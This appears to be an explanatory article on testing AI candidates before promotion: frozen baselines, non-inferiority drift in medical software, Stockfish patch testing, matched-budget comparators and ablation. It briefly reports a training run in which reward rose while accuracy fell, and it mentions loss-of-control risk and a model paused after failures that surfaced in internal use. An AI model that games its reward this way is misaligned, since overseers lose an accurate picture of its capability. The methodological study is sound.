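# Falsification before promotion: testing AI candidates against frozen baselines, independent comparators and sealed holdouts

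## What does it mean to try to falsify an AI candidate before promoting it?

Falsification before promotion is a way to decide whether a new version of an AI system should replace the one in use. Developers start by assuming that the new version is no better. They then give it tests it would probably fail if that assumption were true, and they keep the old version in place until the new one passes.

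The *incumbent* is the version in use, and the *candidate* is the version that might replace it. The candidate may be a newly trained model, the same model with a reworded prompt (its set of instructions), or a changed agent (a model that works through a task in several steps using software tools). *Promotion* is the decision to replace the incumbent with the candidate, or to move the candidate to a wider stage of use, for instance from a company's own staff to its customers.

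To compare the two, developers need tasks they can score. They look freely at some of these, the *development set*, while they improve the candidate, and keep back the rest, the *holdout*, for judging. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, calls the holdout "a promise about unavailable information". The promise is that results on those tasks have not influenced the candidate or its settings.

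The *promotion rule* is the list of conditions a candidate must meet, which developers write down before the results come in. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a method for agents that revise their own instructions and tools, the candidate must raise accuracy on the current batch of tasks by a set margin and must not get worse on any recent batch by more than a set tolerance. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer rule for a food-delivery company's customer-service agent. Each new version of the company's own model must at least match the deployed version on a combined score from simulated conversations. It must then hold up on live traffic against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the company wants to replace, and a person must approve the release. The previous version stays available as a fallback.

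Suppose a company runs an agent that repairs small software faults. The candidate is the same agent with an added step in which it reviews its draft before submitting it. On 1,000 holdout tasks, the incumbent solves 700 and the candidate solves 715, but each solves some tasks that the other doesn't.

| | Incumbent solves | Incumbent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate solves | 655 | 60 | 715 |
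| Candidate fails | 45 | 240 | 285 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The two systems get the same result on 895 tasks, so only the other 105 give a reason to prefer one over the other. The candidate alone solves 60 of those, and the incumbent alone solves 45. Promoting the candidate would therefore make the product worse for anyone who depends on those 45.

### Popper, Mayo and the limits of the analogy

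The word "falsify" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that observations can refute a general law but never establish it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", which remains a guess even after a thousand white ones. Scientists should therefore look for the tests most likely to show that a theory is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a theory that survives is only "corroborated", which for Popper was no evidence that it is true. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, expressed the idea in terms of probability. In Mayo (2018), *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, a claim is severely tested to the extent that it passes "a test that probably would have found flaws, were they present". Agreement with a claim is no evidence for it if the method was practically bound to produce that agreement. A developer who tries fifty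 prompts on the same twenty tasks and reports the best score therefore has no evidence from that score, because one of the fifty was nearly sure to look good.

Mayo's example is a set of cancer trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010. More than 100 patients signed up for chemotherapy that a prediction model would match to their tumours. A student had complained that the model's developers removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When two outside researchers, Baggerly and Coombes, repeated the analysis with separate training and test data, the predictions were no better than chance.

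Testing an AI candidate is only loosely analogous to falsifying a scientific theory. "This candidate is better" is usually a claim about an average, so none of the 45 lost tasks refutes it alone. Popper's account also gives a developer little reason to rely on a candidate that survives testing. Critics such as Wesley Salmon objected that corroboration concerns only past performance, whereas a developer promotes a candidate because of how it will perform next month. Mayo's version of falsification suits the purpose better because it is based on how often a testing method would let a flawed claim through.

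A developer who keeps the incumbent after a candidate fails a test has not shown that the candidate is worse. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a test that an algorithm with a particular flaw will seldom pass. It treats a failure to pass as inconclusive, because a sound algorithm can also fail. The test itself can also be faulty. Overgrid, a project that develops computer players for a strategy game, once asked for a search budget of 60 and got 800, because its software replaced values below 100 with a default. The developers threw out all 864 games.

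The largest omission is that promoting a candidate is an action as well as a conclusion. Mayo and Spanos (2006) discuss an old dispute in statistics over whether a test's error rates should guide "inductive inference" (roughly, what to believe) or "inductive behavior" (roughly, how to act). Unlike a physicist, who can leave a question open for years, a developer has to run one version or the other tomorrow, and cost affects that choice.

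In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a system that tries to improve its own research agent, a candidate scored 0.944 on practice tasks against the incumbent's 0.927. Both scored a perfect 1.000 on the held-out tasks, so those tasks could not have shown that the candidate was better. The system rejected the candidate because it cost 2.02 times as much to run as the incumbent, and the promotion rule allowed only 1.5 times. Jiang and colleagues let a replacement fall short of the incumbent's quality by a fixed tolerance, provided that it is cheaper and does not increase serious violations. Their final model scored 96.07 on the combined measure, against 96.10 for GPT-5.4, and cut the serving cost per order by 70.5 percent. *GUARD* (2026), another method for self-revising agents, promotes a candidate only when its net gain exceeds the harm to tasks the incumbent handled better, after an allowance for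 noise. If every lost task counted in full, the repair agent's net gain of 15 would not exceed its 45 losses.

### Two ways to be wrong

A *false promotion* replaces the incumbent with a candidate that is no better across the whole population of tasks from which the test tasks are sampled, and a *false rejection* turns away a candidate that is better across that population. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines a false promotion this way and lets the developer set a minimum worthwhile improvement, which can be zero. Promoting a candidate that only ties with the incumbent counts as a false promotion because, as *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) explains, replacing a running model carries cost and risk even when nothing improves.

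False promotions are common under the simplest rule, which accepts any candidate that beats the incumbent on the data used to select the candidate. Sunaryono applied that rule to five collections of prediction tasks, then scored each accepted update on data set aside from the start. Between 12.5 and 25.6 percent of the accepted updates were no better than the incumbent on that data. The share was 38 to 64 percent when the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, and at most 4 percent when the gain was above two points. The repair agent's gain of 1.5 points falls between those two groups. The percentages come from small models making predictions from tables of data and should not be applied to an agent, though small gains are probably no safer there.

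Developers who demand more evidence make fewer false promotions but reject more good candidates. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) traces this trade-off in the approval of manufacturing processes, where a heavier penalty on false acceptance lets fewer bad processes through but fails more good ones. A stricter rule does not always make the final system much worse. Sun and colleagues ran an automated search for better classifiers of forest cover, with a strict promotion rule and with several looser ones. Up to 20.7 percent of promotions were false under the looser rules and none were under the strict one, yet the strict rule's final system came within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. This result comes from one dataset, with evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples, and a team with 200 examples should expect a larger gap.

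How strict the test should be depends on how harmful a false promotion is compared with a false rejection. If they are equally harmful, promotion is worthwhile once the candidate is more likely than not to be better. If a false promotion is ten times as harmful, promotion is worthwhile only when that probability exceeds ten elevenths, or about 91 percent.

For a shop's chatbot prompt, promoting a bad candidate may do about as much harm as rejecting a good one. A bad prompt does harm until someone notices and restores the old one, while an overcautious team goes without an improvement every day. Small errors can still add up. *Regimes* (2026), which describes an improvement loop for a system that answers questions from long conversation histories, warns that a series of promotions, each showing no harm distinguishable from noise, can leave the system no better than it was partway through.

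In medical devices the same drift is called bio-creep, and a worse model can misguide decisions about patients, as Sunaryono notes. The Duke patients were exposed to that risk. Falsely rejecting a better model also harms the patients whose illness it would have caught, so a rule that refuses all change is not safe either.

For a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, returning to the old version would not undo some harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for estimating the severity and probability of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyber offence and from loss of control. Danger can also begin well before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and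 the company paused access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a pause at an earlier stage, when the company put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs. For models this capable, even the move from training to staff use is a promotion, and a mistaken one can cause harm.

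### Three claims that sound alike

A candidate that scores 715 against 700 has done better on that test, but people tend to infer more than that from the result. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined ten public leaderboards and checked whether the model with the better average also led by a meaningful margin, won on most tasks, and kept its lead when a few datasets were removed. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the model with the better average failed at least one of these checks, even with lenient thresholds.

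The claim that a candidate is better on the tasks that matter goes beyond its test results, and it can be false in several ways. One is that the candidate's lead in the test was luck. Overgrid's developers had a candidate that led by 0.84 points on three sets of starting conditions, with a 95 percent interval from −5.17 to +6.84. They chose not to promote it and ran twelve new sets, on which it trailed by 0.35 points.

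The candidate's lead may also be real but limited to the kind of task it practised. *GRASP* (2026), which presents a method for agents to write reusable instructions for themselves, added that method's acceptance check to five rival methods and tested them on a benchmark of medical tasks. All five improved by 1.6 to 15.0 points on the kind of task they had practised, but none improved on a different kind. GRASP gained 23.7 points on the unfamiliar tasks with the same check, so improvement on them was possible.

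The score may also measure the wrong thing. Coston gives the example of developers grading hiring algorithms against past hiring decisions, where an algorithm can score well by reproducing old prejudice. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Keeping the holdout clean does not fix this. With any holdout, one of Meiklejohn's rules for finding improvised passages in concert recordings would have mistaken several minutes of composed music for improvisation.

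Even if a candidate is better, its new idea may not be the reason. The repair agent's review step also gives it more computing time, so a plain second attempt might have won the same 15 tasks. Overgrid's developers check whether a new setting ever changes a move, since one that never does cannot explain a win. A company can reasonably promote a candidate without knowing why it is better, but if its developers credit the wrong part, they will keep paying for that part and building on it.

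### The sequence from start to finish

Checks that don't use the holdout come first, because developers learn something each time they open a holdout, which makes it a less independent test afterwards. *Regimes* uses its held-out tasks only once per candidate, and only after the candidate has passed on the development tasks. The full sequence for the repair agent is as follows.

1. Freeze: the developers store the incumbent with its model version, prompts, tools and settings, fix the candidate in the same way, and write down the promotion rule.
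2. Compare: they run both systems on the same development tasks and count the tasks on which the results differ.
3. Simplify: they give a plainer system the same budget, here the incumbent with a second attempt instead of a review step, and see whether it does as well.
4. Vary: they take out the review step, reword tasks and change settings that ought not to matter, to learn whether the gain disappears when it should and persists when it should.
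5. Open the holdout: they run the frozen incumbent and the frozen candidate on the 1,000 tasks and obtain the 60 and the 45.
6. Decide: they apply the rule as written, and if it requires the customary 5 percent significance level the incumbent stays, since two equally good systems would give the candidate at least 60 of the 105 about 9 percent of the time.
7. Record: they file the result, the 45 lost tasks and the variants they abandoned on the way, so that nobody proposes the same change next spring as if it were new.
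8. Approve: a named person reviews the evidence and would have to sign before any candidate that met the rule could replace the incumbent.

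## Why freeze the baseline, and which version should be frozen?

The repair agent's 15-task lead depends as much on the incumbent's 700 as on the candidate's 715. If the incumbent has changed since its developers last measured it, part of the lead may come from that change. A *frozen baseline* is a reference system that developers store with all its settings, so that they can compare every later candidate with the same system.

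### What has to stay the same

The score depends on the test and the *harness* (the software that sends the model its prompts, runs its tools and keeps its memory) as well as the model, so recording the model's name isn't enough. For the repair agent, the developers would store the following.

| Part | What to store | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights (the numbers that training produced), or the dated version if another company hosts the model | The provider updates the model and keeps its name |
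| Prompt | The full text, with any examples and inserted documents | Someone edits a line during an outage |
| Harness | The code version, including rules for retries and memory | An update adds a second attempt after an error |
| Tools | Their versions, descriptions and permissions | A search tool starts to return newer pages |
| Sampling settings | The temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words) and the number of attempts | A software library changes its default |
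| Inference budget | The limits on text generated, steps and time | A faster machine fits more steps into ten minutes |
| Grader | The checking code, or the grading model and its prompt | A new release accepts an answer format that the old one rejected |
| Tasks | The exact wording, files and correct answers | Someone repairs a faulty task |

A hosted model is the hardest of these to freeze, because the provider holds the weights. Jiang and colleagues cite their limited control over GPT-5.4's behaviour and update schedule as one reason to replace it in their customer-service agent. Using a dated version helps, but only while the provider keeps offering it.

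Suppose the incumbent solved 700 tasks in March and the candidate solves 715 in June. In between, the provider improved the hosted model that both systems use, so the incumbent would now solve 712. A developer who uses the March score credits the candidate with 15 extra tasks when its review step added only 3. A grader that became more lenient in May would cause the same kind of error. Running both systems in June, on the same tasks and with the same grader, removes most of this error because the update helps both.

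If the developers also kept the incumbent's answers from March, they can find out what changed by grading those answers with the current grader. If the score rises to 712, the grader has changed. If the old answers still score 700 but a fresh run scores 712, the difference comes from the model, the tools, the settings or chance.

Chess programmers have an easier job because their programs run on their own machines. Volunteers who develop Stockfish, a free chess program, test proposed changes, called patches, by playing the patched program against the current one. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* tells them to submit a signature with each patch. The signature is the number of positions the program searches in a standard benchmark, and if it is wrong, the code is probably not what they meant to test. For some tuning runs, the guide also suggests a budget counted in positions instead of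 seconds, because volunteers' computers differ in speed.

Developers still sometimes mix up test results from different versions. In May 2026, a Stockfish developer reverted a change because the two test results cited for it came from different code (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641*, 2026). The merged code had passed one test and failed the other.

### The latest version or the original

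The incumbent is the obvious baseline because the decision is whether to replace it. But each promoted candidate becomes the next incumbent, so the baseline changes with every promotion. The alternative is an *anchor*, a fixed early version that remains the baseline through many promotions.

The difference matters most when developers accept candidates that may be slightly worse, for instance because they cost less. The largest loss they will accept is the *non-inferiority margin*. Suppose the repair agent's team sets it at 1 point, or 10 tasks in 1,000. The first cheaper version solves 690 tasks, the next solves 680, and after ten promotions the agent solves 600. Each promotion stayed within the margin, but the agent has lost 10 points in total. In general, *n* updates with a margin of *m* points can lower the score by up to *n* × *m* points.

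This is the worst case, and gains from other updates may cancel some of the losses. But even in the worst case, the team would have trouble noticing the loss from one promotion to the next. When two versions get different results on 105 of the 1,000 tasks, as in the earlier example, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the chance error) is about 1 point, so a 1-point loss is hard to tell from luck. A 10-point loss against the original would be obvious, even if the two versions differed on 300 tasks and the standard error rose to 1.7 points.

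Comparing candidates only with the anchor isn't enough either. If several updates have raised the agent from 700 solved tasks to 800, a candidate that solves 720 would still beat the original, and the team could promote it even though it solves 80 fewer tasks than the current version.

### Bio-creep and how approval policies handle it

This drift is the bio-creep mentioned earlier. Statisticians knew it from drug trials, where a new drug may only need to be not much worse than the last one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied it in medical software. That year the US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update an algorithm under a protocol agreed in advance, with no new review each time. Because software is quick and cheap to change, creep has more chances to occur than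 it does with drugs.

Their simulated product sorts patients into those with and without a disease. It has two scores: sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable relative to an earlier version if neither score falls by more than 5 points and at least one rises. The study compared six policies:

- *Fixed* keeps the original for good.
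- *Blind* approves every update.
- *Baseline* tests each update against the original.
- *Reset* tests each update against the latest approved version.
- *BAC* and *BABR* test each update against every version approved so far, and also limit how often the policy errs over time.

The table gives the sensitivity, in percent, for three of the simulations. The first two columns give the sensitivity of the version in use at the end, and the last gives the average over the whole run.

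| Policy | Updates slowly get worse (end) | Updates get better and worse in turn (end) | Updates train on ever more data (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| Blind | not reported | 71.1 | 92.2 |
| Baseline | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 |
| Reset | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
| BAC | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 |
| BABR | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 |

In the first simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the scores swapped roles each time. Each update was acceptable relative to the one before, but two consecutive updates together lowered both scores by 1.25 points. Reset approved about nine updates on average and lost 7.3 points of sensitivity, more than the margin allows for any single update. A real manufacturer is unlikely to make 200 worsening proposals in a row, as the simulated one did, so the result is more useful as proof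 that creep can happen than as an estimate of how often it does.

Baseline did badly in the second simulation, which Feng and colleagues consider more realistic. The proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. By then almost any proposal could beat the original, and Baseline approved about 42 updates, many of them worse than the version they replaced. Reset approved fewer than three and ended 5 points higher.

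BAC, short for "bad approval count", did nearly as well as the better simple policy in both cases. A bad approval is one that is unacceptable relative to *any* version approved earlier. BAC keeps the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each new candidate's tests use part of this 0.2 budget, and that part becomes available again once the tests are more than 15 rounds old. Spread evenly over 15 candidates, the budget allows each one a false-approval chance of about 1.3 percent, compared with 5 percent under Reset.

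BAC compares a candidate with the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Because a candidate has to pass every comparison in that order, each comparison can use the candidate's full 1.3 percent. BABR works similarly but enlarges the budget whenever a candidate proves better than the last proven improvement. It doesn't enlarge the budget for approval alone, because a manufacturer could gain repeated approvals by switching back and forth between two equivalent versions.

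This caution delays improvements. In the third simulation, every policy except Fixed ended with a sensitivity above 95 percent, but patients waited longer for the better versions under BAC, so its average sensitivity was 1.5 points below Reset's and almost 10 below Blind's. Feng and colleagues also concede that neither BAC nor BABR can control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and leave only the updates in between to an automatic policy.

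All of this assumes that patients stay much the same. In a further simulation, the ranking of the models changed over time, and updates that were worse on average looked better at certain moments. BAC approved some of them and ended with a sensitivity of 63.3 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for the original model without updates.

Keeping the original algorithm isn't safe either, since it can get worse as patients and medical practice change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a method that learns how cautious to be. It runs many approval strategies at once, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have done well on recent patients. It can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty that the designers set in advance. If the population changes only by limited amounts, the average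 loss never exceeds that penalty plus a small margin.

In simulations and on real data, the method declined more often when performance kept dropping and approved updates quickly when conditions were stable. Its guarantee doesn't depend on how good any earlier version was, whereas a comparison with an incumbent or an anchor does. But the method needs correct answers for a fresh sample of patients in every round, and somebody has to handle the cases it declines.

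### The Stockfish reversal of January 2020

Stockfish shows the same problem outside a simulation. Its developers measure strength in Elo points, and between nearly equal players 1 Elo changes the expected score by about 0.14 percentage points. A patch normally has to pass a short test, with 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move, and then a long test with six times as much time. Both tests are sequential, meaning games continue until the results clearly favour one of two Elo values, called the bounds.

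The Stockfish project announced with version 11 that it had changed its test bounds to catch more improvements. The short test now checked whether a patch's effect was closer to −1 or +3 Elo, and the long test whether it was closer to 0 or +2. One patch that passed on 23 January increased the penalty for a trapped rook, after Stockfish had lost games because of trapped rooks. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200123-1803* (2020) reports 11,520 wins and 11,130 losses for the patch in 88,713 long games.

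The project also runs regression tests, in which the latest code plays a fixed earlier release, and by the end of January one of these tests showed a loss. On 31 January, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848* (2020), the developers removed five recent patches, including the one for the trapped rook. They had tested each removal separately, and all five passed. Without the rook patch, the program won 12,492 long games and lost 12,466, so the patch's lead of 390 wins was gone. Without all five, it beat the version that had them by 1,079 wins to 964. The regression test then came out neutral, and the project decided to make its bounds stricter.

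Five days later the bounds were −0.5 and 1.5 for the short test, and 0.25 and 1.75 for the long one. Developers can change their minds about effects this small even with extensive testing. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200205-1242* (2020) records a patch that passed under these bounds by restoring a bonus for advancing the king into enemy territory, which another developer had removed only days before on the grounds that the program was no weaker without it. The patch doubled the bonus and needed 171,466 long games to pass.

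Players and programmers argued about the cause in the forum thread *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches* (Deberger, 2020). Deberger wondered whether programmers had been wrong to assume, for more than a decade, that small improvements add up. Another participant blamed lax bounds in the short test and developers who try variant after variant until one passes. A third pointed to an earlier measurement in which the true effects of submitted patches averaged −1 Elo with a standard deviation of 1. If those effects follow a bell curve, only about 16 percent of patches improve the program. With so few good candidates, false promotions can make up a large share of the accepted patches even when the test seldom errs.

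The trapped-rook results suggest luck, since a real gain should have reappeared in 97,332 games. But patches that help separately can also interfere with each other. In another thread, *Stockfish patches*, a participant noted in July 2019 that the program's lead over Stockfish 10 had stayed between 22.8 and 24.1 Elo although developers kept accepting patches. The participant suspected that the developers were testing several patches at once, each against a version that lacked the others. The repair agent's team would run the same risk if one developer added the review step while another rewrote the prompt, because each change might beat the old agent without anyone testing the two together.

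### Tests that let developers remove things

If developers test every addition but never remove anything, a program fills up with parts that no longer help. Stockfish therefore accepts a patch that removes code if the program doesn't get weaker. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives the example of a feature that a developer wants to delete. Testing the program without the feature against bounds of −5 and 0 is the same as testing the feature against bounds of 0 and 5, so the feature stays only if it passes that test again.

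Stockfish tests removals with bounds of −1.75 and 0.25. In an example from the Stockfish guide, a simpler formula for scaling the program's evaluation passed the long test with 24,686 wins and 24,547 losses. The guide warns that even a harmless removal can fail. It also limits this easier test to simplifications, bug fixes and a few cases developers have discussed beforehand, so that nobody uses it to get an ordinary patch through. The project had accepted the change it reverted in May 2026 on the basis of this easier test, although the change altered the program enough to need the stricter one.

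Removals can cause drift too. A removal whose true effect is a loss of 0.75 Elo, halfway between the two bounds, has about an even chance of passing a single test and a one-in-four chance of passing both the short and the long test. Ten such removals would weaken the engine by 7.5 Elo, which is another reason to keep playing against a fixed release. The repair agent's team could use a removal test on an old prompt line that nobody dares to delete, provided they also keep comparing against a fixed version.

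### When the anchor goes out of date

The main objection to a frozen baseline is that the work changes. The customer-service agent in CARE follows written rules on matters such as refunds and compensation, and staff can revise them at any time. An answer that was correct in January may be wrong in June. If the team froze an old version of the agent with January's rules and tested it on June's, almost any candidate would beat it, and the win would not be evidence that the candidate was good. Jiang and colleagues therefore build the simulated test from the latest rules, then freeze that test while they evaluate a candidate.

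Their system also suggests an answer to the objection. Because the agent reads the rules as part of its input, a team can give the old model the new rules without changing its weights, then measure how much the newer model improves on it under those rules. Jiang and colleagues define the conditions for replacing GPT-5.4 separately for each combination of rules, tools and prompts, so a failure under one combination shows up even when the average is good. They also store each past failure with the rules in force at the time, and use several versions of the rules in training. A team could likewise keep old test tasks usable by giving the agent the old rules with them.

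CARE's live comparison measures each deployed version against the same model, GPT-5.4. User satisfaction with the first version was 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's, and with the latest it was 1.7 points above. Comparing each version only with the one before it would not have measured the gap to GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 is a hosted model, so it works as a fixed baseline only while OpenAI keeps it unchanged and available.

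Keeping both comparisons answers the objection. The repair agent's team would decide each promotion by comparing the candidate with the incumbent, and would run the anchor on the same tasks at every promotion or after every few. Suppose the incumbent leads the anchor by 100 tasks, and three promotions later the new incumbent leads it by 70. The team should stop and investigate the loss, even if all three candidates passed. This takes less testing than BAC's comparison with every approved version, but the team may find the problem later.

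An anchor can also become too weak to be useful. When Pollock worried in *Stockfish developmental progess on pause* that progress had stalled, Next Chess Move was playing every new version against Stockfish 7. The new versions were about 365 Elo stronger, so they scored roughly 89 percent. With a good patch or a bad one, a new version wins most of its games against such an opponent, so telling the patches apart takes more games than it would against an equal. The site later changed its anchor to Stockfish 14 and then, according to its older pages, to Stockfish 15.

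A team that replaces its anchor should run the old and new anchors once on the same tasks. If the repair agent's new anchor solves 90 more tasks than the old one, the team can continue the old record by adding 90 to each later candidate's lead over the new anchor on those tasks.

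## Would a simpler system with the same budget do as well?

Once the repair agent's developers have frozen the incumbent, they can trust that it solves 700 tasks, but they still don't know why the candidate solves 715. The candidate's review step uses extra computation, and the developers may also have spent two weeks wording the review prompt, while nobody has changed the incumbent's prompt since its release. With the same computation and attention, the incumbent might have solved 15 more tasks too.

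In a *matched-budget comparison*, developers give a simpler system the same resources as the candidate and see whether it does as well. Any system they compare the candidate with is called a *comparator*. A good comparator here is the incumbent with two attempts per task and a rule for choosing between them. If it also solves 715 tasks, reviewing a draft is no better than trying again. If the company still wants the 15 extra tasks, it can get them this way without maintaining a review step.

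### What has to match

Money is the easiest resource to match. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the promising ones. The first simple method asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second works in rounds and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems. The first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second on six. ShinkaEvolve's added complexity brought no clear advantage, but it ran only once per problem because the runs were expensive, so these counts don't settle which method is best.

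A comparison at equal budget is still unfair if one system's prompt contains more expert knowledge. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for packing circles into a square includes expert hints about where to put the large ones. It reached its published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. The range of solutions a system may search also affects its result. On one problem, where lower is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482.

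For the repair agent, both systems should have the same model, tools, background information, development tasks and feedback. If the candidate can run a project's tests before it submits a repair, the comparator should be able to as well, unless access to the tests is the new idea being tested.

Computation is harder to match because developers can count it in several ways. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) defines a speedup as the amount of a resource the baseline needs to reach a target, divided by the amount the new method needs, and notes that the resource may be text processed, steps, arithmetic operations or seconds. The choice of resource can change which method wins. For example, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports that Muon, an *optimizer* (a procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training), makes strong progress per step but needs further engineering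 to make up for its slower steps. A team should match whichever resource it will run short of, which is time if customers are waiting for the repair and probably money if repairs run overnight.

Tuning is the part of the budget developers most easily forget. Most language-model developers train with the AdamW optimizer, and many papers have claimed that alternatives are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care. Changing one setting, the learning rate, in an AdamW recipe that several of the earlier papers had used made training up to twice as fast, which matches the largest of the claimed gains. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and on the largest models tested, with 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage fell to about 1.1 times.

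Giving every system the same settings isn't fair either. The best value of one setting, weight decay, was about 0.6 for an optimizer named Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) notes that a new optimizer may look worse than it is if it inherits AdamW's settings. Each system needs the same number of tuning trials and should then be compared using its own best settings. Gains that remain after such a comparison can be real. *Survey of Optimizers* cites a later large-scale study in which Muon and another alternative, SOAP, again beat AdamW.

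### Taking the candidate apart

A matched comparator shows whether the whole candidate is worth its budget. Developers use *ablation* to find out which part helps, removing or replacing one part and measuring the difference. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes two basic designs. *Leave-one-out* starts with the full system and removes one part at a time, while *add-one-in* starts with the baseline and adds the parts one after another. Stockfish's removal tests are leave-one-out ablations whose results determine whether the part is kept.

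For the repair agent's review step, an ablation would go as follows.

1. Measure the full candidate on the development tasks, along with its computation per task.
2. Take out the review step and spend the computation it used on something plain, such as a second attempt.
3. Retune what is left, with as many trials as the full candidate had.
4. Run the reduced system on the same tasks and count those on which the results differ.
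5. Put the review step back and repeat with the other parts, and then with any parts that might depend on each other.

Without step 2, the reduced system lacks both the review and the computation it used, and the developers can't tell which loss caused any drop in completed tasks. Step 3 matters because the developers tuned the rest of the system around the part they are removing. They may have prompted the candidate to write a quick, rough draft because a review would follow. If they delete the review and keep that prompt, the agent submits rough drafts, and the review looks more valuable than it is. Wen and colleagues found that good settings for one optimizer were often poor for another that worked in a similar way, which is a reason to expect this problem.

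Step 5 is for parts that help only in combination. Suppose the candidate has two new parts, the review step and a tool that runs the project's own tests. The table shows how many of 1,000 tasks the system solved with each combination.

| | No test tool | Test tool |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 700 | 703 |
| Review | 702 | 740 |

The two parts add 2 and 3 tasks when tested alone, so a developer who tested only this way would discard both. Leave-one-out testing instead makes each part seem worth nearly the whole gain.

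Removing only the review lowers the total from 740 to 703, a loss of 37 tasks, and removing only the tool lowers it to 702, a loss of 38. These losses add up to 75, although the two parts together gained only 40. The *interaction*, the gain that appears only when both are present, is 740 − 702 − 703 + 700 = 35 tasks. In this case, a review helps mainly when the agent can see which tests fail.

*RPMS* (2026) uses this four-way design to test an agent on simulated household tasks with written rules, a memory of past episodes, both, or neither. With a small model, a standard agent completed 48 of 134 tasks. Rules alone raised the completion rate by 14.9 percentage points, and rules and memory together raised it by 23.9.

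The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so testing every combination of four parts takes 16 runs. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses eight, chosen so that each part's own effect can be separated from the joint effect of any pair. However, some pairs' joint effects can't be separated from each other with only eight runs.

A part may still matter even if removing or replacing it changes nothing. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) swaps the parts of an investment system for ideal versions, one at a time. When a swap brings no gain, the paper records the result as unresolved, because a later part may be ignoring the improved input. Removing a part can also help, as in *MADE* (2026), where an agent that searches for new materials did better without a tool that scored its candidate structures.

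### Improving the harness or simply trying again

For agents, the simplest comparator is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Gideoni and colleagues used automated systems to design agents for competition mathematics, and every system chose a design that did worse than this comparator on the test questions. The systems had picked designs that scored well by chance on small validation sets.

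Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, put the same challenge to *harness evolution*, in which a second agent reads the records of past attempts, edits the harness, runs the tasks again and repeats. Earlier studies had not compared this with simply making more attempts, and had measured the final harness on the tasks used to improve it. Wang and colleagues gave four methods a budget of five attempts per task:

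- *Parallel sampling* makes five independent attempts with a fixed harness and picks one.
- *Sequential refinement* also keeps the harness fixed, but each attempt builds on a summary of the one before.
- *Harness evolution* revises one harness shared by all the tasks.
- *Harness scaling* revises a separate harness for each task.

All four started with a harness that offered little more than a command line. The test was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling software or recovering a damaged database. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two runs each. *Pass@1* is the success rate of a single attempt or chosen answer, and *pass@5* is the share of tasks solved in at least one of five attempts.

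| Method | Without tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | not reported |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

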